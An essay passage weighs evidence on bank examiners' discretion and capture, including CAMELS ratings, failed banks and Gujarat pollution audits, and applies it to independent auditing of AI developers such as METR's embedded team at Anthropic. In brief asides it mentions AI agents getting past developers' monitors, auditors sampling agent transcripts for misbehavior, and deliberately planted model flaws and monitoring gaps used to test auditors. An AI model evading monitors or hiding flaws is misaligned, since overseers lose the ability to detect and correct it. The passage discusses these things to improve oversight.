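The proposal resembles the limit that Agarwal and colleagues tested, since both would make management count for less. But the researchers' formula has fixed weights and still gives management the largest one, while the proposal deletes an instruction and sets no weights. The two examiners in the earlier example could keep weighting management at 60 and 30 percent. If the change led them to use 45 and 15 percent instead, they would get 2.45 and 2.15, and both would give the bank a 2. They would agree more often, but they would also give a bank like Silicon Valley Bank a passing grade.

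The new threshold for bad management ratings might add a source of disagreement among examiners, because it uses the undefined phrase "material financial risk" that Campbell reported on. Two examiners who find the same weakness in a bank's management would have to decide whether it is financial and material enough to count, so some of the disagreement over how much weight to give a weakness could become disagreement over what the phrase means.

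Supporters of limits on examiners' discretion reasonably complain that a well-capitalized, profitable bank can get a bad overall rating, and the restrictions that come with it, because an examiner dislikes its procedures. The bank may find it hard to dispute an examiner's impression of its managers, and the evidence on how much examiners disagree suggests that another examiner might have had a different impression.

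Critics reply that management problems often precede financial ones. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future trouble. Amit Seru, who co-wrote "Weighted Noise", made a similar argument in *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* (2026). He was responding to the Federal Reserve, which was already cutting supervisory staff and telling examiners to pay less attention to documentation before the proposal came out. Seru wrote that management ratings are imperfect but help predict declines in asset quality and earnings that often don't show up on balance sheets. He opposes treating supervision as a mechanical exercise, but he doesn't object to all limits and thinks machine learning could help supervisors calibrate the weights.

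Recent scandals and failures offer evidence for both sides. Starling Insights summarizes three from Campbell's reporting. Signature Bank had a satisfactory management rating for years before it failed in 2023, although the FDIC later identified management failures as the central cause. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners lowered its management rating the year before it failed. At Wells Fargo, a scandal over sales practices emerged when the bank's finances gave no cause for alarm, so a rating that focused on financial risk might have missed it. Signature is evidence against trusting examiners' judgment of managers, and the other two cases are more favorable to it. But all three are famous because something went wrong, so they don't show how often examiners criticize managers whose banks turn out to be fine.

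There is also a case for keeping management important in the rating but grading it better. Scott (2026), in *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management*, wants regulators to work with banks and others on shared rules for evidence, frameworks for analyzing it and examples of useful metrics. This would address the disagreement over the management grade itself, which fixed weights do not.

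AI auditors could do something similar with a vague question such as whether executives take safety seriously. Every auditor might have to examine a developer's last ten decisions to release a model, find out who objected to each, and record what happened to the objection. The auditors could still disagree about whether the executives had listened, but they would be judging the same decisions.

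## What examiners' judgment adds to the numbers

Agarwal and colleagues found that examiners' judgment helps predict trouble at a bank. Other studies of banks and factories suggest that judgment catches some problems that fixed measures miss. However, bank examiners are much better at recognizing imminent trouble than trouble that is years away.

### Do departures from the figures contain information?

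Beyhaghi and colleagues studied the ratings the Federal Reserve gives bank holding companies, which own banks. No other agency rates these companies, so differences between agencies can't affect the results. The study covers 25,245 examinations of 2,593 companies from 2005 to 2023. As with CAMELS, examiners choose an overall rating from 1 to 5 without a formula.

The researchers predicted each company's rating from its previous rating, its size, its profits, and its equity, securities and loans relative to its assets. For some companies, they could add more financial ratios and stock market data. The predictions explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. Extra data helped little. Among publicly traded companies, using 34 variables instead of six raised the share explained from 68 to 71 percent.

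The prediction depends heavily on the previous rating. If two companies have identical figures but one was rated a full grade worse last time, its predicted rating is about 0.7 grades worse this time. An examiner chose that previous rating, so the prediction already includes some earlier judgment, and the study measures only what the latest examination added.

Actual ratings differed from the rounded predictions by 0.22 grades on average, which means that roughly one in five was off by a grade. Beyhaghi and colleagues reasoned that if examiners departed from the predictions arbitrarily, they would do so about as much everywhere. If they were using private information, they would depart further where they could learn more than the public knows. The second pattern is the one they found:

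| Comparison | Difference in the average departure |
|---|---|
| Examiner's office over 50 miles away, compared with under 25 | 0.033 grades smaller (15%) |
| Off-site examination, compared with on-site | 0.027 grades smaller (12%) |
| Publicly traded company, compared with privately held | 0.042 grades smaller (about 20%) |

Working off-site affected the size of examiners' departures mainly at privately held companies. At publicly traded companies, which investors and analysts already watch closely, departures were about the same size whether examiners worked on-site or off-site.

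This is decent evidence that examiners learn something from their visits that changes their ratings, but it doesn't show that the ratings become more accurate. If a charming chief executive misled an examiner, the examiner's ratings would also depart further from the figures.

The effects are also small. On its own, distance explains about 0.1 percent of the variation in the size of departures. When the researchers looked only at companies with a new examiner, distance still mattered but the effect of working off-site almost disappeared, perhaps because few companies switched between on-site and off-site examinations. They found evidence against one rival explanation, that the Federal Reserve chooses the examiner or the type of examination because it already suspects trouble. Neither the type of the previous examination nor later changes of examiner or type predicted the size of the current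 departure.

The companies' later performance is a better test of accuracy, but the results are hard to interpret. When a company's rating was one grade tougher than predicted, its assets were 5.9 percent smaller the next year. The effect was nearly as large after the researchers adjusted for each examiner's usual strictness, which they take as a sign that the rating contained real information. But a company might also shrink after a mistaken bad rating, because the same restrictions follow. Tomy adds that the researchers treat their estimated departures from predicted ratings as exact, which makes such results look more statistically certain than they are.

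Bad loans are a more informative measure. A year later, companies with unexpectedly lenient ratings had slightly more of them, by 0.1 percentage points of assets, when the average was 1.3% of assets. If the examiners had been lenient because they knew something good about these companies, the companies should have had fewer bad loans. Unexpectedly tough ratings didn't predict more bad loans, but a company may clean up its lending after a tough rating. Agarwal and colleagues avoided that problem by looking at loans made before the examination, so their study is better evidence that unexpectedly tough ratings contain information.

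Beyhaghi and colleagues also found lasting differences in strictness between examiners. An examiner whose ratings of other companies had been a full grade tougher than predicted rated the next company about 0.25 grades tougher than predicted. Examiners as a group also became stricter or more lenient over time. During the 2008 financial crisis, the average rating was as much as 0.28 grades more lenient than predicted. By 2014 it was 0.08 grades tougher than predicted, and it was lenient again in the years before the bank failures of 2023.

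The leniency in 2008 may partly reflect slowness, since banks' figures were getting worse faster than examiners could revise their ratings. A regulator couldn't have found this leniency by sending a second examiner to each bank, because it was bias rather than noise, and both examiners would probably have been lenient. AI auditors who share an optimistic view of the technology could likewise agree with each other perfectly and all make the same mistake.

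### Do examiners see failures coming?

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) compares examiners' ratings with bank failures, using confidential records of more than 200,000 bank examinations from 2000 to 2023, when about 550 banks failed. In the last year before failure, 70 percent of the failing banks' ratings were 5s, the worst rating, and only 7 percent were 1s or 2s. But over the last five years before failure, about half of the ratings were 1s or 2s.

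They compared the ratings with a few financial figures: profits, reliance on expensive funding, and loan growth over the previous three years. The table gives the chance that each method would assign a higher risk to a bank that later failed than to one that didn't, with both picked at random. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| When the bank failed | Ratings | Financial figures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
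| Within a year | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| In two to three years | 76% | 83% | 86% |
| In four to five years | 66% | 78% | 79% |

Judgment adds more to the figures than the first row suggests. Only about 0.3 percent of the banks in the data were within a year of failing at any given time, so even a low error rate among healthy banks produces many false alarms. Suppose a regulator wants a warning list just long enough to include a tenth of the banks that will fail within a year. According to the appendix by Correia and colleagues, 30 percent of the banks on the list would fail if the regulator used only the figures, 28 percent if it used only the ratings, and 50 percent if it used both.

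That large improvement suggests that examiners know things about a bank close to failure that these figures don't capture. For failures four or five years away, adding the ratings hardly improves the list.

Examiners seem to overlook the danger of rapid growth. Banks whose loans had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail in the next five, but their ratings were only slightly worse than other banks'. The share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed historically low from 2000 to 2007, while lending boomed. Correia and colleagues, who called ratings "reactive, rather than proactive" in slides for a 2026 conference, suggest that supervisors may neglect distant risks, as investors do, or may think the drawbacks of restricting a bank that looks successful too great. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), a history that goes back to 1863, also found that simple public accounting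 figures make failures highly predictable.

Tomy thinks predicting failure a year ahead is an easy test, since a well-known accounting formula predicts corporate bankruptcy that far ahead with 95 percent accuracy. Supervisors might also protect their reputations by giving a 5 only once a bank was obviously going to fail. And supervisors usually decide when a bank closes, so when they give a 5, they are partly predicting their own decision. All but 28 of the 557 failures since 2000 happened on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers to close banks.

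The improved warning list partly answers Tomy. If examiners only repeated what was obvious from the figures, adding their ratings wouldn't have removed so many false alarms. But the comparison used only a few figures, and a better formula might have removed some of those false alarms without the examiners' ratings.

The figures also depend on examiners. Banks often correct their financial reports after an examination, and a bank within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of lowering its reported equity in the following quarter. Equity is what would be left for the owners after the bank paid its debts. On average, equity as a share of assets fell by about 9 percentage points in the five years before failure, and about 4 of those points came from corrections to earlier reports.

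Using the uncorrected reports made the predictions only slightly worse. But banks wrote even those reports knowing that an examiner would check them. Nobody knows how well the figures would predict failure if examiners stopped visiting, so the result doesn't show that a formula could replace them. An AI auditor who relies on a developer's own incident counts should likewise want someone to check how the developer counts incidents.

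### Seeing a problem and acting on it

A correct warning is of little use if nobody acts on it. US banking law leaves most responses to supervisors' discretion, but a rule called prompt corrective action requires regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Congress passed the rule in 1991 to make bank failures less costly.

Correia and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of failed banks had faced some kind of public enforcement action beforehand, but only about 25 percent had faced prompt corrective action. The fixed trigger seems to come too late. A bank counts as critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity falls below 2 percent of its assets, and only about a fifth of failing banks had reached that point within a year of failure. In the final quarter before failure, 57 percent had.

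The rule was fixed, but making it work often took an examiner's judgment, partly because capital depends on what a bank says its loans are worth. A bank can therefore delay the trigger by not admitting its losses. Some banks reported equity just above the 2 percent line, then revised their reports and turned out to be below it.

The contrast between 80 and 25 percent overstates the case for discretion, though. The 80 percent figure includes mild measures such as written agreements, and it doesn't show that supervisors acted early enough. About 35 percent of the surviving banks had also faced some action. Some of those actions may have been false alarms, and others may have saved the bank.

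Correia and colleagues estimated the effects of stricter supervision using the rotation of banks between state examiners and stricter federal ones. Chance largely determined which of these banks were due for a federal examination when the 2008 crisis hit. Stricter supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an overall failure rate of 3.4 percent. Among banks that failed, it brought closure forward by more than a year and reduced the cost to the deposit insurance fund by about 9 percent of the bank's assets, though the cost estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 116 failures. Stricter supervision also reduced lending.

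So lenient supervisors probably let some insolvent banks stay open. Studies of accuracy don't measure this drawback of discretion, because a supervisor can recognize that a bank is in trouble and still give it more time. However, the study can't show how strict supervisors should be, since closing a bank or cutting its lending in a crisis also does harm.

### Silicon Valley Bank

At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors missed one problem and were slow to act on another. Lowering its management rating to 3 in 2022 was a good use of judgment, because the bank was still profitable and its loans were performing well. (Correia and colleagues give its overall rating as 2, not the 3 that Agarwal and colleagues report, apparently because they mean its rating before that downgrade.)

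But the examiners also gave the bank a satisfactory 2 for liquidity and for sensitivity to market risk, the two areas that caused its failure. The bank's published annual report for 2022 listed paper losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and its equity was only about $16 billion. No one had written a fixed rule to compare the two numbers, but such a rule would have flagged the risk.

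Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of how the Fed had supervised Silicon Valley Bank. The review, published in April 2023, concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they didn't do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to make it improve its risk management, and still hadn't finished.

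According to the review, part of the reason was a change in policy and culture. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. More examiners or a more accurate rating would not have solved that problem.

A rule might have helped if it governed the response to examiners' findings rather than the findings themselves. For example, regulators could require that any serious finding still open after six months go to a more senior official, who must either act or explain in writing why not. The examiner would still decide what counts as serious. An AI developer could agree to a similar rule, under which its auditors' unresolved serious findings would go first to its board and then to the public. Unlike a capital threshold, this rule wouldn't depend on a number the company calculates itself.

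### Choosing where to look

Judgment also helps inspectors decide where to spend their time. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, whose inspectors check whether factories exceed pollution limits.

The study covered 960 highly polluting plants. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers randomly chose 481 for extra inspections and compared them with the other 479. Each of the 481 was guaranteed an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter. The regulator couldn't choose which of these plants got the extra visits, but it continued to inspect whichever plants it liked in the comparison group.

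The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but plants complied only slightly more often. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the regulator often already knew which plants were the worst polluters, and it typically penalizes those plants. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that a random inspection imposed only about half as much cost on a plant as a normal one.

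Duflo and colleagues then built a model of how the regulator picks its targets. The regulator concentrated heavily on plants it suspected, so half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. In simulations using the model, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment did not measure this difference directly, because it added random inspections but never removed the regulator's own.

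This is strong evidence for giving inspectors discretion over where to look, but it provides little evidence about discretion over the verdict. Inspectors in Gujarat compared a plant's pollution with a numerical limit, so they had much less to interpret than someone grading a bank's management. An audit of an AI developer could similarly let investigators choose which models and training runs to examine while holding them to fixed definitions of a violation, at least where such definitions exist.

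Random checks are still worth keeping. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution despite its skill at targeting, and a regulator that visits only the plants it suspects won't learn which others it was wrong to trust. Suppose an auditor has time to read 500 of the million transcripts a developer's AI agents produced last month. She might choose 400 because they look suspicious and pick the other 100 at random. The suspicious transcripts are more likely to contain the worst incidents, but the random ones give her a rough idea of how common misbehavior is and might reveal a kind she didn't know to look for.

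### The lack of outcomes in AI

Researchers can't yet test auditors' judgment of AI developers in these ways, because there have been only a handful of audits and no catastrophes to compare the verdicts with.

Waiting for a longer record won't help much. Suppose auditors examine nine developers every year for ten years and approve all of them, and no catastrophe follows. That would be 90 correct verdicts in a row. But if each developer had a 3.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record would still be

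(1 − 0.033)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.05

By the usual statistical standard, the record could barely rule out a risk of 3.3 percent. At that level of risk, there would be a 26 percent chance every year that at least one of the nine developers caused a catastrophe. Nobody could tell from the clean record which auditors were good, either, because a careless one who approved everybody would have the same record as a careful one.

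Unfavorable verdicts are no easier to check, because a company that gets a warning may improve its safeguards or simply be lucky.

AI auditors could look for intermediate outcomes, as Agarwal and colleagues did with troubled loans. For example, they could estimate how likely a developer's agents are to get past its monitors in the next six months, and check later. With enough of these forecasts, one could compare auditors with each other and with a simple formula. But small incidents may have different causes from large ones, just as overdue loans and bond losses have different causes at a bank. Companies may also fail to detect some incidents, and models change so quickly that an auditor's record from two years ago may be weak evidence of her skill with the current ones.

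Another option is to create cases with known answers. A developer could train a hidden flaw into a model, or leave a gap in a copy of its monitoring system, and see which auditors find it. Several teams could audit the same case separately, some with a checklist and others without. This would be the most direct way to compare the two approaches, and it wouldn't require waiting for a disaster. But it would test how well auditors find flaws that someone already knows how to plant, which may be easier than finding new ones.

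## Whether assessors are captured, and whether checklists prevent it

Some auditors have reasons not to report the flaws they find. Supporters of fixed criteria hope rules will protect audits from capture, because a friendly auditor has less room to be lenient once everyone knows what counts as a failure. Evidence from banks and factories only partly supports this.

Capture can happen in at least four ways:

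| Route | Why an auditor might go easy | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The company, or people who own shares in it, fund the auditor | Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it |
| Career | The auditor hopes to work for the company | An evaluator discusses a job with the developer she is assessing |
| Access | The auditor needs the company's cooperation for the next audit | A developer can end an arrangement that it entered voluntarily |
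| Familiarity | The auditor likes the staff or sees the world as they do | Evaluators and developers' employees share offices and friends |

The remedies differ too. Paying auditors from a common pool wouldn't affect their friendships with people at the company, and replacing the audit team every two years wouldn't help much if the company still chose and paid each new team.

### State and federal examiners at the same bank

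The best-known study of lenient bank examiners is *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), whose final version came out in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014. Sumit Agarwal and Amit Seru, who co-wrote it, later worked on "Weighted Noise".

Under the Riegle Act of 1994, a state regulator and a federal one take turns examining many state-chartered banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. The federal regulator is the Federal Reserve for its member banks and the FDIC for the rest. All of these regulators use the CAMELS form and its definitions. Because the schedule doesn't depend on the bank's condition, a consistent gap between state and federal ratings of the same bank probably comes from differences between the regulators.

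Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly offset this by upgrading banks more often. The two kinds of regulator differed on all six components of the rating, and most on management, where examiners have the most discretion. That fits the argument for fixed criteria, but the gap didn't disappear for the components that depend more on figures.

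Banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital under federal examiners. Some of these changes began shortly before a federal examination, which suggests that banks prepared for the tougher examiner. If so, the true difference in toughness is larger than the measured one.

Still, "Noisy Experts?" suggests that the agency an examiner works for explains only a small part of the disagreement between examiners, so eliminating leniency in state offices would leave most of that disagreement in place.

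The leniency may have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had higher rates of bank failure, and more of their banks couldn't repay money from the government's 2008 rescue program. The FDIC also got lower prices when it sold the assets of troubled banks there. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found a similar pattern for individual banks. The more lenient state examiners were with a bank, compared with federal ones, the more likely it was to fail later.

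These comparisons are weaker evidence than the ratings, because nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random. A state in a deep recession might have had both more failures and more sympathetic examiners. Correia and colleagues, who also used the rotation, found that stricter supervision in the 2008 crisis made banks more likely to fail. Both findings could be right if lenient examiners let problems grow for years and strict examiners then close the worst banks sooner.

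Before the 1994 law, many banks faced both a state and a federal examination in every cycle. Afterward the two alternated, which cut paperwork but made supervision more lenient than having the tougher regulator there every time. A developer that alternates between a strict auditor and a lenient one could similarly benefit from more lenient scrutiny.

### Why were the states more lenient?

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues later changed their minds about the role of capture. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012), the first version of their paper, suggested it was part of the answer. Banks paid assessment fees to state regulators but not to federal ones, and a bank that disliked its state regulator could look for a more lenient one in another state. Bigger banks pay higher fees, and the difference between federal and state downgrades was larger for bigger banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* called the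 evidence on the causes "far from conclusive".

By 2013 they had a different explanation. Local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other cause they tested, and state examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was doing badly. They also found more leniency in states that lacked money and skilled staff, but no support for corruption as an explanation, including the "revolving door", in which examiners go easy on banks that they hope will hire them. The 2014 article likewise reported no support for regulators' self-interest as an explanation.

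A state examiner who gives a bank a lenient rating because closing it would hurt the town isn't captured in the usual sense, since she gains nothing. An AI auditor could be similarly lenient if she believed that one developer was more careful than its rivals and that a harsh report would only help them, and even full disclosure of her finances wouldn't reveal that motive.

### The state supervisors' reply

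The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' professional association, objected strongly to the 2012 version. CSBS (2012) complained in a letter to the authors that the paper's opening example of inconsistent oversight, the failed bank Washington Mutual, had only federal regulators. The complaint is fair, but the paper's statistics don't include that bank.

The letter's main objection is that state and federal examinations aren't really separate. State and federal staff regularly discuss their findings, join many of each other's examinations and usually agree on the rating when they examine a bank jointly. The paper therefore couldn't treat each rating as the work of one agency. This cooperation should make the ratings more alike, though. It makes the size of the gap harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain why federal examiners downgraded banks so much more often.

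CSBS also rejected what it saw as the paper's presumption that the harsher rating must be correct. State examiners may know that a local employer is about to reopen, or may fix a problem without a downgrade. CSBS is right that a gap between two examiners' ratings can't show which examiner was wrong. The only evidence on that is the later failures and losses, which have the weaknesses already described.

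A more technical objection is that the FDIC, which shared 86 percent of the examinations in the sample with the states, wasn't simply tougher than they were in the 2012 results. It was more likely both to downgrade these banks and to upgrade them. In the 2013 version, however, state examiners did more of the upgrading overall. The downgrade finding appears in both versions, so it deserves more confidence than the upgrade finding.

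The association was largely right about capture. Its claim that the paper lacked "a single piece of evidence" that banks had captured state supervisors is too strong, since the pattern in fees was some evidence, but the researchers later dropped that explanation. The letter adds that federal supervisors never classed any of the largest banks as a problem bank, though those banks needed enormous federal rescues. Citigroup still had a liquidity rating of 3 while the FDIC's board was discussing emergency help for it.

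CSBS had an obvious interest in defending its members, and it conceded that it couldn't challenge the statistical method because it lacked access to the ratings. Outsiders who want to dispute an AI auditor's verdict will often be in the same position, knowing the process well but lacking access to the data.

### Examiners who stay at one bank

Regulators station teams of examiners more or less permanently at the largest banks. This is the closest parallel to embedded evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic. According to a Ukrainian article on the arrangement (Sizov 2026), the METR team gets company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

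In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine how the New York Fed's supervisors had performed before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, which drew on interviews with staff, found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their bosses, who diluted findings to reach consensus. One person recalled seeing capture "set in" within three weeks on the job.

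Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up. The New York Fed hired several, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organization ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014.

Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked a company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. In one recording, a senior colleague urges her to soften this conclusion, arguing that Goldman did have written rules on the subject. The New York Fed fired her in 2012, after seven months. It rejected her allegations, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit.

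They both had the same criterion from the guidance, but they disagreed about whether Goldman's rules were good enough to count as a policy. Someone scoring OpenAI on SaferAI's rubric similarly has to decide whether a definition of severe harm counts as a risk tolerance. When the wording allows two answers, a boss can insist on the milder one without breaking any rule.

Another recording shows how examiners depend on access. Goldman had agreed to hold some shares for the Spanish bank Santander, in a deal that a senior Fed official called "legal but shady". After examiners questioned Goldman about it, one of them suggested reassuring the firm that their curiosity wasn't criticism, so that it wouldn't become reluctant to disclose such deals in future. The concern was reasonable, because examiners learn less from a bank that is afraid to talk, but if they worry about this at every meeting they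 may never criticize anything.

A set of interviews and one dismissed employee's recordings show that such behavior needn't involve bribes or job offers, but they are too little evidence to tell how common it is.

Lucca, Seru and Francesco Trebbi, who also co-wrote *Inconsistent Regulators*, looked for broader evidence on job offers in "The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation" (2014), using a large collection of online résumés to trace moves between bank regulators and private employers. More examiners moved to private employers when enforcement was intense, whereas one would expect fewer to move at those times if they traded leniency for jobs. More people also joined the regulators in those periods.

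The authors suggest that banks hire former examiners for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when enforcement is strict. This would give an ambitious examiner a reason to be tough, or to favor complicated rules that few outsiders understand. Fixed criteria could create the same incentive in AI if the people who write a 200-item audit standard can later sell their services to companies that must pass it. However, the study compares totals for places and periods, so it can't rule out that some individuals traded favors.

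US law also limits when bank examiners can take jobs at the banks they examined. A senior examiner who spent at least two months of her final year at the regulator examining a bank can't work for that bank for a year after she leaves the regulator. AI evaluators could put similar terms in their employment contracts.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

"Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013) reports the most direct test of whether a fixed standard prevents capture. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran this experiment on private auditors in Gujarat, India, at the same time as their experiment with factory inspections there.

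Gujarat required certain polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year, who measured their emissions and reported the results to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants and changed the arrangement for them over two years:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
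| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed price |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated a random sample of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay in the second year for accurate readings |

The limit for particulates, tiny specks of soot and dust, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter of chimney gas. Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded it, but the engineers' measurements put the share at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit.

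Under the reformed arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the particulate standard. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once were more honest under the reformed one, so the difference wasn't only due to which auditors got the work. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

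So a numerical standard did not protect these audits from capture. An auditor who depended on the plant for his fee and for next year's contract could write down a number he hadn't measured. If anything, he knew from the exact limit which number to write. The researchers changed four things together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, but they did not change the standard.

The standard was still useful because it let the engineers catch false readings by measuring the same chimney again and comparing the two numbers. If the auditors had instead graded each plant's commitment to the environment from 1 to 5, a second opinion might have differed, but nobody could have proved that the first was dishonest. A fixed criterion makes capture easier to detect, but has little effect on it unless someone repeats the measurement.

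An AI audit would be harder to repeat. The engineers needed only a probe and permission to climb a chimney, but a second AI auditor would need the developer's logs, its models and some of its employees' time. A checklist could still help, since the second auditor could recheck a random tenth of the items instead of repeating the whole audit.

### Who funds AI evaluators

Outside evaluators of AI developers disagree about which kinds of payment are acceptable. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It does use the companies' models for free, through what it calls "significant free tokens".

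Other evaluators have different policies. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price and refuses any work where payment depends on the result, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows the nonprofit to take money from developers and their employees if it discloses the amounts. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, but unconditional donations from Anthropic employees made up 32 percent of its 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees made up 6 percent.

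| Evaluator | What it takes from developers or their staff | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Free use of models | Refuses companies' money and their employees' donations |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | Pay never depends on the result, and staff with a financial interest sit out |
| Transluce | Employees' donations, free computing | Publishes the shares, and staff with a significant financial interest sit out |

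Apollo's rule against pay that depends on the result would not have been enough to prevent capture in Gujarat. Auditors there knew that a plant could hire someone else the next year, so the plant didn't have to promise a bonus for a good reading. Fees are a smaller worry if an evaluator has many clients and can afford to lose one, but that is difficult when only a few companies build frontier models.

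Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is closest to the one that failed in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose the firm and pays for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

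A month later Anthropic published criteria under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, though it might not want to lose the business. Operationally, any embedded team depends on the company for nearly everything it sees.

### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

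The blogger SE Gyges, who rejected Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, also argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent of Anthropic. Gyges's main reason is familiarity. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to step aside, and that METR as a whole might fail such a test.

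Gyges also traces METR's funding. METR grew out of an organization funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR later received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the donors meant the money for METR all along but admits having no proof.

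This is a much weaker link than a fee. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and it lists a wide range of donors, so losing one might not do it serious harm. Free tokens are a more direct benefit, because they come from the companies METR evaluates and it would otherwise have to pay for them.

The attacks soon became political. In a post on X, Bass (2026) called for a congressional investigation and alleged that METR depended on the rising value of Anthropic shares held by a foundation that funds AI safety groups. He also accused the same network of funders of spreading alarm about AI to make evaluators more important. His statement that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" contradicts METR's account of its funding and conflates a donor's investment with the company's money. His theory is also very hard to refute, because he could read a mild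 report on Anthropic as protecting the investment and a harsh one as spreading alarm.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI catastrophes. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

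AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is true, and the same shortage of expertise makes fixed criteria attractive. The shortage explains assessors' ties to the companies, but those ties can still do harm. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Readers can then discount a verdict, but they can't work out from the disclosure how much to discount it.

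The banking research found no support for the revolving door as a cause of leniency, but found that regulators with too little money and staff were more lenient. This suggests taking complaints about assessors' resources more seriously. Gyges also complains that METR had about 35 employees while Anthropic had thousands, though this has attracted less attention than the marriages. A small team may accept a company's explanation because it has no time to check it. Still, the banking study was about government employees, whom a bank can't dismiss.

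Gyges's case is strongest on access, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. But the new embedded arrangement, as Sizov describes it, removes one source of pressure, Anthropic's power to veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under an older agreement that included this veto for their October review of Anthropic's risk report, though they report that the company's comments changed none of their conclusions. Under the new terms, Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data or details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

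These terms protect a report METR has already written, but not its chance to write the next one. Fixed criteria wouldn't protect that chance either, but a guaranteed period of access might. For example, Anthropic could promise METR two years of access, which it could end early only by persuading an arbitrator that METR had broken the rules.

### A checklist for independence

Evaluators have also tried to prevent capture with a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds large gaps in the standard.

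One checklist item is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. METR's October assessment of Anthropic accurately recorded a "No", although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites. The item also misses people who recently left a developer. For example, a former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the checklist for that report did not mention his old job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

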